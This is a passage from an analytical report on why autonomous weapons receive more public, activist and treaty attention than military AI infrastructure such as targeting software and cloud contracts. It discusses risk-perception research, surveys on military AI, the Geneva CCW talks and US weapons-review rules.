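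The volunteers made only small hypothetical payments, and a treaty negotiator has more time and better advice than they did. Still, the result suggests why a small chance of a massacre by machines could worry people nearly as much as a large one, while they judge the risk of a database error by its probability.

### Does vividness persuade anyone?

Dread and availability are reasons to expect vivid harms to attract attention, but the evidence that vividness itself changes minds is much weaker than most people assume. Psychologists usually follow Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, whose definition of vividness includes closeness to the person in space, time or the senses. In a typical experiment, two groups receive the same argument, but only one group's version includes photographs, a personal story or concrete words.

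Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed such experiments in 1982 and judged the effect "weak if existent at all". In 1988 they and two colleagues reported that participants thought vivid messages were more persuasive, but the messages didn't change their attitudes any more than dull ones did. If campaigners and reporters also think vivid messages are more persuasive, they will choose dramatic images whether or not the images work.

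Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found that vivid messages moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.43) and intentions to act by 0.39 (0.23 to 0.56). A standard deviation is a measure of how much people's answers normally vary. Without the outlying studies, the effects fell to 0.17 and 0.22.

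These effects are modest. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.31 means that a random person who saw the vivid message would be more persuaded than a random person who saw the dull one about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if vividness made no difference. For an effect of 0.17, the figure is 55 per cent.

Even these estimates may be too high. Blondé and Girandola left out experiments that reported non-significant results without the underlying averages, which removes weak effects from the pool. The published results also looked lopsided, as they would if journals had rejected small studies that found nothing. A formal test for this bias fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions). Blondé and Girandola concluded that such bias was unlikely, but p-values this close to the usual threshold of 0.05 do little to rule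 it out.

The effect varied widely between experiments. It was larger when people could remember the information, as the availability heuristic would predict, though only eight experiments on attitudes measured memory. It was also larger for positive topics, such as an attractive product, than for negative ones, such as a disease. Most participants were students, and most topics were health or advertising. On this evidence, vividness may help a seller's polished demonstration of targeting software more than it helps a film warning against the software.

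These experiments may also understate the effect of vividness, because in nearly all of them participants had to read or watch whatever the researcher gave them. Outside the laboratory people choose what to read, and a vivid story may have more influence because more people open it. An experiment that compares two versions of one message can't detect that. So the findings count against the claim that killer-robot imagery is unusually persuasive, but they leave open the claim that it gets more people to look.

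### Averages and individuals

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg criticized the psychometric approach. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), he calculated that the model explains only about 20 per cent of the variation in raw data on perceived risk, and that availability and similar biases account for a minor part. The model explains even less of the variation in how far people tolerate a risk or demand its reduction, perhaps 15 per cent, according to Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*. That figure matters more here because safety scrutiny is closer to a demand for action than to a feeling of fear.

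Both 20 per cent and "almost perfectly" can be true, mostly because the first describes individual ratings and the second describes averages. Suppose each person's rating of a hazard is the sum of a part that depends on the hazard's dread and unfamiliarity, with a variance of 1, and a personal part, with a variance of 4. The model then explains 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent, of the variation in individual ratings. If researchers average the ratings of 100 people, the personal parts largely cancel out and their variance falls to 4/100, so the model explains 1/(1 + 0.04), or 96 per cent, of the variation in the averages.

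Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, confirm that averaging makes the model appear to explain more than it does. They also note that most studies that avoided averaging changed the question, from why some hazards seem worse than others to why some people worry more than others. The low and high percentages therefore don't always measure the same thing. A later study, *Participant-focused analysis*, offers some evidence that the classic model can also account for differences between people.

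Sjöberg also objected that the nine scales leave out people's sense that a technology tampers with nature, which he argued in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002) is an important factor in whether they accept it. In a later paper, he added that novelty matters little, and that replications prove little if they all repeat the same misleading method. The point about replications probably applies to Fox-Glassman and Weber, who copied the original items and scales as closely as they could.

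Both percentages are useful, for different purposes. An editor choosing a front page or a politician choosing a cause is guessing how people will react on average, which dread predicts well. Dread is a poor guide to whether a particular official will query a contract, because that depends on one person's reaction.

### What people think about military and civilian AI

The most useful survey on military AI is recent. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, had the polling company Ipsos question 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, not at all appropriate, to 7, completely appropriate. Three uses were lethal and three were not, and within each group the AI had more or less freedom to act. The average ratings in three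 of the countries were:

| Use of AI | UK | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.39 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.08 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.91 | 5.06 |
| Identify possible targets for future air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 5.03 |
| Suggest attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.93 |
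| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.42 |

In all nine countries, people gave the lowest rating to the system that kills without human intervention. The rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the UK. The question described a defensive system, and an attacking weapon would probably have scored worse.

The fourth row is the closest to Maven. British, German and French respondents rated it almost exactly the same as drones that jam radios. They were responding to whether the machine makes the final decision, and the questions did not prompt them to consider how many more strikes the software makes possible.

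Jungherr and colleagues then tested which broader attitudes were associated with support for all six uses combined. Most people objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions, and in Germany average agreement with this objection was 5.79 out of 7. But people who scored one point higher on the objection scored only 0.01 lower on support for military AI, which is indistinguishable from zero. Support was 0.45 higher for each additional point on the benefits of AI to society, and 0.17 higher for each additional point on hawkishness.

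People seem to apply the principle only where it literally fits. When Jungherr and colleagues looked at the fully autonomous system alone, the objection did predict lower support, with a standardised effect of −0.17, against −0.02 for the six uses together. People's views of AI's benefits were still a much stronger predictor for that system, at 0.74. The weak combined effect is harder to explain by nearly everyone objecting equally, since German answers on the principle varied about as much as German answers on AI's benefits.

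These results only partly support the vividness explanation. Respondents were uneasy about the use that is easiest to picture as a horror, and their unease didn't extend to the software behind ordinary strikes. But general attitudes toward AI influenced opinion most, and these have little to do with battlefield images and could apply as readily to a language model or a data centre as to a drone. The affect heuristic fits the strong effect of perceived benefits, but it fits poorly with the finding that people who saw AI as riskier were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents want their own side to have a technology because it is dangerous.

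None of the six questions mentioned a cloud service, a supply of chips or a contract for a foundation model, so the survey provides no direct evidence on whether people worry less about infrastructure. Another limit is that respondents rated how appropriate each use was, and someone can approve of a use and still want it inspected. Many had no opinion; for example, 326 of the 1,000 French respondents gave no rating for the autonomous system. Fieldwork ended on 2 March 2026, two days after the strike on the school in Minab, so nearly everyone answered before hearing of it.

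In surveys about civilian AI, people's concern also depends on the application. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, published a survey in 2023 of more than 4,000 adults in Britain on 17 uses of AI. About nine in ten saw the detection of cancer risk as beneficial. Driverless cars and autonomous weapons caused the most concern, at 72 and 71 per cent. Cars worried people as much as weapons did, perhaps because they were picturing a machine that might hit them. The 17 uses didn't include cloud computing or chips. In a second survey in 2025, 72 per cent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, so the wish for rules isn't limited to the frightening applications. Pollsters do ask about data centres, but mainly about living near them and how much electricity they use.

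Experts see less danger in AI than the public does, as they did with nuclear power. Philipp Brauner and colleagues compared 1,110 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts on 71 scenarios ranging from health care to warfare. The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more useful. In their overall opinions, the public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, and the experts gave it about a third as much. People who write technical requirements for government contracts may resemble the experts more than the public. If so, they would worry less than the public about both weapons and servers, and the difference in concern between the two could be smaller inside a ministry than outside it.

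In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested something close to a popular version of the complaint about infrastructure, that dramatic scenarios crowd out duller and more present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, people read headlines about AI as a threat to human survival, about its immediate harms, such as bias, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

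This is good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed stock of worry. It is less decisive about infrastructure, because Hoes and Gilardi named the immediate harms when they questioned participants, which is like showing everyone in the car experiment the full diagram. People who are asked about biased algorithms remember that they dislike them, but they may overlook the harms of a cloud contract because nobody asks about them.

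### From people to institutions

An institution's attention can be fixed even if a person's isn't. A parliamentary committee has a limited number of sitting days and a newspaper has one front page, so a hearing on autonomous weapons may displace one on cloud contracts. Public fear can influence which subject gets attention, particularly where media and pressure groups increase that fear through what Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) call the social amplification of risk, or through an availability cascade, in which publicity reinforces itself.

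Survey answers can't explain who gets to review a contract. An official whose rules require a legal review of every new weapon must review even a boring one, but may have no power to review a cloud service that seems alarming. Dread may have influenced the people who wrote those rules, but a survey of today's public can't test that historical claim. Jungherr and colleagues also didn't observe what governments or companies do with public opinion. Their results show which policies people would tolerate, which leaves officials a lot of discretion.

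Slovic and colleagues mention a case from the 1970s that dread and ease of imagining don't easily explain. The US government spent millions of dollars estimating the chance of a reactor meltdown, but engineers typically didn't calculate the probability that a dam would fail, even though about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir first filled. A bursting dam is easy to picture and can kill many people at once. When the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed engineers who had been certain they had solved the problems that came up during construction.

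## Why campaigns and treaty talks settled on autonomous weapons

A danger attracts organised attention only when somebody publicises it, recruits allies and finds a forum where officials have to respond. Campaigners have done this for autonomous weapons since 2012. Research on risk and activism suggests several features that make a danger likely to get this treatment, and a cloud contract lacks most of them.

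### How concern grows or fades

Kasperson and colleagues compared the flow of information about risk to a stereo receiver, which can strengthen or weaken a signal. News of a danger passes through "stations" such as scientists, regulators, journalists, activist groups and friends. Each station selects part of the news, interprets it and passes on a changed version. Amplification happens as the information travels and again as people and institutions respond to it.

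As information about an event spreads, its effect on the public depends on how much of it there is, whether experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what symbols it carries, such as the mushroom cloud for nuclear energy. The response also depends partly on the event's signal value, which is what it seems to reveal about future dangers. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people understand trains, while a small reactor accident can cause a great deal if people conclude that nobody fully controls the technology. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 probably killed nobody, yet it led to stricter regulation and reduced operation of reactors worldwide.

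Stations can also mute a risk. Radon in homes, smoking and driving without a seat belt were all well-documented causes of death, but the public showed little interest in them. The selection can begin inside the agency that assesses the risk. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency examined ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain that leaded petrol also released into the air. The public was very worried about food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on those, although it knew that petrol was a significant source of exposure. Officials who assess a military system under similar pressure could concentrate on the weapon and neglect the software and servers behind it.

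Kasperson and colleagues offered a framework for research and left open whether it could predict which risks would be amplified. *Social amplification of risk* later tested the framework with data on 128 hazard events. Amplification did much to shape the events' social and economic effects, but it was also systematically related to the hazards' characteristics. Campaigners and journalists therefore probably can't turn just any danger into a public cause.

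*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how concern about a danger can spread through an "availability cascade", in which some people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it, and some endorse it because they would lose approval by disagreeing. Each person who voices the belief makes the danger easier to bring to mind, which persuades more people. Kuran and Sunstein called people who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs", whether they work for companies, governments or charities. They thought most of these people believe their own warnings, and that their campaigns often draw attention to neglected problems, though some do great harm.

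Small differences can decide whether a cascade starts. Suppose one of 100 organisations will campaign against a weapon whatever the others do, a second will join once one is campaigning, a third once two are, and so on up to the last, which waits for 99. All 100 end up campaigning. But if the second organisation waits for two others instead of one, the campaign never grows beyond its first member, even though the other 99 organisations are as willing to join as before. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter used a similar example, about people joining a riot, and Kuran and Sunstein built on his work. If campaigns form this way, the lack of a worldwide movement against military cloud contracts is only weak evidence that people don't care about them.

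As a cascade grows, people who doubt the danger fall silent, which Kuran and Sunstein called an "unavailability cascade". This does not explain why infrastructure gets little notice, because it concerns doubts about the danger under discussion, not other dangers. Their footnote that the same process can dampen concern about serious risks is more relevant. An official whose colleagues all treat a cloud purchase as routine may keep quiet about any misgivings. Kasperson and colleagues described crowding out directly, writing that repeated stories draw attention to one problem and away from competing ones.

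None of this shows that fear of autonomous weapons is mistaken. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, criticised Sunstein for overlooking how far disputes about risk are also disputes between cultural outlooks. The objection to autonomous weapons partly reflects such an outlook. Someone who thinks it wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person won't be reassured by evidence that the machine makes fewer errors than a soldier. If these weapons get more scrutiny than their contribution to military capability would justify, people may be objecting on moral grounds rather than misjudging the probability of harm.

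### What activists take up

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink studied international campaigns on human rights, the environment and violence against women. They found that campaigns did best when they opposed bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially where a short and clear causal chain led to somebody responsible, or the denial of equal opportunity in law. Harms with diffuse, structural causes were harder to campaign on, although activists could sometimes single out a deliberate act within a larger problem. For example, they blamed infant deaths on the way companies marketed baby formula.

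Charli Carpenter, another political scientist, asked why activist networks ignore so many issues that seem to qualify. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014) and earlier articles, she argued that a few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers. Other groups follow when a gatekeeper adopts an issue, but an issue that gatekeepers decline usually fails to gain wider support. Gatekeepers consider an issue's merits, but also whether it suits their mandate, whether another group already leads work on it and how it would affect their relations with partners. In one of her cases, the circumcision of infant boys, opponents can point to bodily harm, a vulnerable victim and a very short chain of blame, yet the leading human rights groups didn't take up the issue.

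The table applies these tests to an autonomous weapon and a cloud contract. The entries are judgments, not measurements.

| Test | Autonomous weapon | Cloud contract |
|---|---|---|
| Drama | A machine hunts and kills a person | Computers run in a warehouse |
| Symbols | Robots from films | Office software |
| Signal value of a failure | Suggests that armed forces have lost control of a new technology | Looks like an ordinary computer fault |
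| Bodily harm | The purpose of the product | Depends on what the customer runs |
| Causal chain | One step from machine to victim | Runs through software, analysts, commanders and a weapon |
| Fit with gatekeepers | Suits groups that have campaigned against other weapons | Falls between groups working on arms, privacy and corporate conduct |

The autonomous weapon meets the criteria less easily than the table suggests. Most of the campaigns Keck and Sikkink studied had real victims, whereas the campaign against autonomous weapons began before anybody could name one. The physical chain from weapon to victim is short, but blame is harder to assign. One of the campaigners' main complaints is that nobody may be answerable when such a weapon kills the wrong person, since designers, commanders and operators all contributed. This complaint is part of how the campaign drew attention.

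That approach could work for a cloud contract too, because responsibility is at least as scattered there. A campaign would still need to connect victims to a particular provider, and it would probably need leaked documents to do so. A good investigation can trace harm to a provider more directly, so the length of the causal chain doesn't depend only on the technology.

### Thirteen years in Geneva

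Academics raised the alarm first, and in 2009 four of them founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control to press for limits on armed robots. According to Carpenter, the big humanitarian organisations initially showed little interest, partly because the subject sounded like science fiction. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London the following April, as a coalition whose founders included veterans of the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions.

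Autonomous weapons were as easy to picture in 2009 as in 2012. The main change was that a gatekeeper had joined, which is evidence that organised interests matter and that vividness alone isn't enough. If anything, the weapons' resemblance to those in films held the issue back at first. The evidence isn't conclusive, because American drone strikes had become a major controversy in those years and would have made any warning about armed robots more timely.

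Also in April 2013, Christof Heyns, a UN investigator of unlawful killings, urged governments in a report to suspend work on such weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) credit his report with galvanising the international effort. They note that it seldom mentioned AI and concentrated on robotics. The talks inherited this emphasis and have mostly avoided tying the definition of an autonomous weapon to any particular technology.

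That November, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular arms through separate protocols, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. Informal meetings began in Geneva in 2014, and the members created a formal group of experts in 2016. In 2017 campaigners showed diplomats *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones murder students. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a resolution expressing concern about the weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by 2026.

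The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. In September 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that US and Russian resistance had put agreement in doubt. Before the decisive conference in November, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to advancing military technology. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations.

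Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). If all 98 belong to the CCW, they make up about three-quarters of its members. The count is the campaign's own, but other accounts of the conference agree that most countries favoured a treaty.

Løvold (2026) described in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text shrank over the last two days. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main provisions in square brackets to mark them as still in dispute. On Friday a proposal for a "framework protocol" appeared, which few people seemed to understand. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft included the wording "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected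 to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the main points match an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to develop rules by 2028 but did not decide whether the rules would be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" while conceding that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

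Public attention does not always lead to binding rules. A coalition of charities and a pope have called for restrictions on autonomous weapons, and diplomats have met about them for more than a decade, but the CCW still has no protocol on them. It is largely true that diplomats discuss these weapons and ignore infrastructure, but the weapons do not face strict international control either.

### Decision support systems

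Blanchard and Bruun call autonomous weapons a "clear, prominent and dramatic example" of military AI. They compare these weapons with decision support systems such as Maven. They divide targeting into four phases, and the two technologies overlap in only one.

| Phase of targeting | Autonomous weapon | Decision support system |
|---|---|---|
| Set overall goals | No role | Mostly an aspiration, though wargaming software may influence goals |
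| Identify targets and choose how to attack them | No role | Suggests and ranks targets, and helps to choose munitions |
| Carry out the mission | Identifies, selects and attacks targets | Tracks targets and suggests courses of action |
| Assess the results | No role | Helps to estimate the damage |

In the Minab case, the outdated record caused the error while staff were identifying targets, so even a strict treaty limited to autonomous weapons wouldn't have covered the strike.

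Decision support's wider reach doesn't prove that it is more dangerous. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a soldier may attack immediately, but if decision support software makes the same mistake, somebody still has to accept the result and act on it, and may catch the error first. Blanchard and Bruun warn that this protection weakens when users trust a machine's output over their own judgment, or work so fast that they just approve its suggestions. The risk then depends on how many suggestions the system makes and how carefully people check them.

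Suppose 1 per cent of the sites a system suggests as targets are wrong. An army that reviews 20 suggestions a day and catches nine out of ten errors will attack a wrong site about once every 50 days. If the same army reviews 1,000 suggestions a day and catches only half of the errors, it will attack five wrong sites a day. The figures are invented, but they show how a system that only suggests targets could cause more harm than a weapon that fires on them.

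The best available measure of diplomatic attention is the number of forums. Since 2023 governments have discussed autonomous weapons in three multilateral settings: the CCW, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, and a series of summits on responsible military AI. When Blanchard and Bruun wrote in June 2025, decision support had no forum of its own, although it could come up in the wider discussions of military AI. Counting forums exaggerates the gap somewhat, since meetings on autonomous weapons can also cover targeting software. Nobody seems to have published a fuller comparison that counts press articles and diplomatic statements on each technology over several years.

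Interest in decision support grew after reports of its use in Gaza and Ukraine. In April 2024, for instance, +972 Magazine described an Israeli system called Lavender that marked people as suspected militants. The timing fits the vividness and information explanations, because the reports described identifiable victims and revealed facts that outsiders hadn't known. It fits the organised-interests explanation less well, because the reports came before any dedicated international process.

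Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for governments:

- Add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons. Diplomats could use what they have learned about human control, but they would have to choose between covering only a few systems and widening the talks until the discussion became superficial.
- Start a separate process. It could deal with matters that the weapons talks have neglected, such as surveillance and personal data, but it would need time, money and new expertise, and its rules might contradict those on weapons.
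- Take no specific approach, and rely on general principles for military AI. This keeps the discussion flexible, but the results would probably be too vague to reduce particular risks.

They think the facts could justify any of the three and that the choice is political. A separate process looks most useful, because many of the likely errors occur before anyone launches a weapon. After Geneva, though, a second set of talks that depends on consensus has poor prospects. None of the options would deal directly with the cloud services and chips the software runs on.

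### Foundation models and the fear of biological weapons

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argued in *Mind the Gap* that debate about the military dangers of foundation models had concentrated on whether these models might help somebody build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. In their view, the focus on this hypothetical danger had hidden the current use of AI for intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

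Khlaaf and colleagues argue that the focus on weapons of mass destruction led governments to favour mainly two remedies, reporting rules based on the amount of compute used in training and limits on releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. These remedies, they argue, did little about military uses. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, set its general reporting threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations, which almost no model had then reached. Meanwhile, companies were offering commercial models to armed forces. Khlaaf and colleagues cite a proposal to use images from OpenAI's DALL-E to help Pentagon computers recognise battlefield conditions, and a contractor that advertised automatic targeting reports.

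Khlaaf and colleagues also worried that the personal information about ordinary people that companies use to train foundation models could help an army or its enemies find individuals, a risk the weapons debate had largely missed. They therefore suggested removing personal data from training sets and keeping military AI separate from commercial models.

The criticism of compute thresholds is fairly sound. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's lower estimate is that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls 16-fold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 6 × 10²⁴ a year from now, and a developer could reproduce it while staying well below the threshold. The threshold would still cover the newest and most capable models, which was its main purpose.

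The claim that concern about one danger distracted people from another is harder to establish. Khlaaf and colleagues don't count the policies, articles or hearings on each subject, and the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi count against the claim, at least for the general public. A simpler explanation is that in 2024 outsiders knew of few confirmed military uses of foundation models. Several of the paper's examples were proposals or advertisements. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that the deadliest examples, Lavender and two other Israeli systems used in Gaza, were not foundation models, but treat them as a precedent for how armies might use error-prone predictions.

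President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the largest models have since passed its threshold. Claude's role in Maven and Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon became front-page news, so few people could now call military uses of foundation models hidden. Campaigners have also broadened their language. In a statement after the Geneva conference that Løvold quoted, Stop Killer Robots director Nicole van Rooijen included "AI in the targeting cycle" among the technologies already on the battlefield. Her organisation evidently doesn't think talking about targeting software weakens its case against autonomous weapons.

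Policy, however, has moved away from what Khlaaf and colleagues recommended. The Pentagon has brought more commercial models onto its classified networks instead of keeping them apart. The public has learned more about foundation models in war through greater publicity since 2024, but this has not made the armed forces less reliant on them.

### The case for a narrow target

Supporters of the Geneva talks can reasonably defend their focus on autonomous weapons on the grounds that a treaty has to specify what it forbids, and governments will agree only to limits whose effects they can foresee. The 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers bans weapons designed to cause permanent blindness but leaves other military lasers alone. The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines covers objects that inspectors can recognise and count. A treaty on military cloud computing would have to distinguish servers used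 to rank targets from servers used for payroll, though the same servers may do both at different times.

On this view, campaigners chose autonomous weapons as much for practical reasons as for their dramatic appeal. Blanchard and Bruun's warning about diluting the talks supports part of this view. Decision support includes software for supply chains, maintenance and humanitarian relief, and most governments would refuse to negotiate over all of it.

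The category of autonomous weapons is not sharply defined, though. Blanchard and Bruun point out that some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. The Patriot air-defence system can engage targets automatically or wait for an operator, so whether it counts as autonomous depends on its setting. A narrow subject also hasn't been enough to produce a treaty in thirteen years of talks. Governments that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions left the consensus forum, negotiated elsewhere, and agreed each ban within a few years of a serious push. The consensus rule may explain the lack of a treaty on autonomous weapons better than any difficulty in defining them.

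A treaty can also be narrow without singling out a weapon. Governments could require a person to check the evidence for each target within a stated period before an attack, whatever software, model or cloud the army used. This rule would apply to the school in Minab but not to payroll. Compliance would be difficult to verify because inspectors can't easily tell how long an officer spent on a file, whereas they can count mines in a warehouse.

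The need for a narrow target explains diplomats' choices much better than defence ministries'. A ministry can examine its own cloud contract without first persuading 128 countries to agree on a definition. It can look at what it plans to run, estimate what the service will add and ask what would happen if a record were wrong.

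## Which safety reviews each kind of contract triggers

Officials mostly examine what the rules require. In the United States, the buyer of an autonomous weapon has to show that it will attack only what its commander intended. The buyer of a cloud service or foundation model has to show that outsiders can't steal, alter or block access to the information inside it. Both reviews can be demanding, but neither requires anybody to estimate how much the purchase will add to what the armed forces can do.

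### Buying an autonomous weapon

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to some news reports, US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The policy also doesn't require a person to control each attack. Designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean a commander deciding when and where to switch the weapon on.

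A purchase goes through these steps under the 2023 text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023):

1. Officials decide whether the product is a weapon system and whether it is autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.
2. They check for exemptions from senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by hitting objects such as incoming missiles, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.
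3. Before formal development, three senior officials must approve the weapon: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They verify that the design keeps attacks within the intended time and area, accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target, and guards against failure and tampering. They also need test plans and a preliminary legal review.
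4. Testers examine the hardware and software in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.
5. Before the weapon enters use, three officials must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. They check the test results, the operators' training and the final legal review. They also check that somebody will watch for changes in surroundings, data inputs or use that could cause failures.
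6. If the algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings later change so much that the old approval no longer covers them, the weapon needs both approvals again.

The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

The exemptions narrow the trigger. A gun that guards a base and automatically shoots down incoming drones, with a supervisor able to stop it, needs no senior approval. If the same gun could also choose to fire at intruders, it would need approval twice. In both cases the reviewers' concern is an unintended attack. They don't have to ask whether the weapon will let the army attempt ten times as many attacks, so adding to the army's capability doesn't trigger even the strictest existing review.

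Outsiders can't tell how often the senior review happens. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not discuss the process for any particular weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, however, recent defence acts entitle the congressional defence committees to notice of any waiver and, until the end of 2029, an annual report on approvals and deployments.

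### The lawyers' review

A separate legal review covers new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to check whether using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. The International Committee of the Red Cross says in *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* that this duty arguably applies to every state, whether or not it has joined the protocol.

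The United States has not joined the treaty, so it has no explicit duty under it, according to *Responsible AI and Legal Review of Weapons* from the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy. In practice, US policy comes close to the treaty. Directive 2311.01 requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons, according to the institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*.

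The US Department of Defense told SIPRI that its policy, unlike Article 36, doesn't specifically require reviews of new "methods of warfare", though its lawyers do give advice on them. This omission matters for software. An army that uses a target-ranking program to plan a thousand strikes a day has arguably adopted a new method of warfare, even if few people would call the program a weapon. A country bound by Article 36 could review the program on that ground. The Pentagon's lawyers might do so too, but without a specific requirement.

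A legal review would have limited value in a case like Minab because the Tomahawk is a lawful weapon. The strike's legality depends on where people aimed the missile and how carefully they checked, and an advance review of the missile can't settle either.

### Where targeting software falls

It is unclear whether the directive covers Maven. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapon systems that identify potential targets, bring them to an operator's attention or rank those already selected, as long as a person makes the final choice. That describes much of what Maven does. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The department's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the equipment, services and people needed to make them self-sufficient, which is loose enough to either include or exclude Maven.

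The directive requires testing and legal review for Maven, but not senior approval, if Maven counts as part of a weapon system, and otherwise doesn't apply to it. A Tomahawk is also exempt from senior approval because it flies to a target that people have chosen. So neither of the two products most directly involved at Minab would have needed the senior approval review, which critics of infrastructure usually cite as the stricter standard. That review includes a check on changes in data inputs, an issue unusually close to what went wrong at Minab.

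Public accounts of the directive are often imprecise. The directive requires rigorous testing of AI inside weapon systems but not of AI outside them, yet NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that it doesn't cover specific testing protocols for AI. The directive also sets out a procedure for approving weapons that attack without further human action, which is hard to reconcile with a defence official's claim in the same article that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

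In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose closing the gap by redefining "autonomous weapon" to cover any agent, embodied or not, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They argue that officials still picture a drone or a munition when they read the term, although the software that directs many drones at once increasingly makes the important choices.

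Bondar and Mande's argument about pictures is close to the vividness explanation, and the proposed definition follows from the directive's wording. But that definition would not cover Maven as people now use it, because officers still approve the targets. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest a much wider scope that covers any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would probably include Maven, and possibly software that schedules fuel deliveries, so the reviews would be very different.

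On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). That month, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to question whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He also asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire, and his question covered systems that recommend targets as well as autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favoured tightening the existing terms.

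It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. The 2023 text is the latest that can be confirmed, so some of the steps above may have changed.

Congress may also put parts of the process into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel approved provisions for the annual defence bill. According to NOTUS, the bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of AI safety testing. It would also forbid the use of AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment. That rule would cover planning software as well as weapons, but the text doesn't describe what that judgment would involve. Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

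### Buying a cloud service or a model

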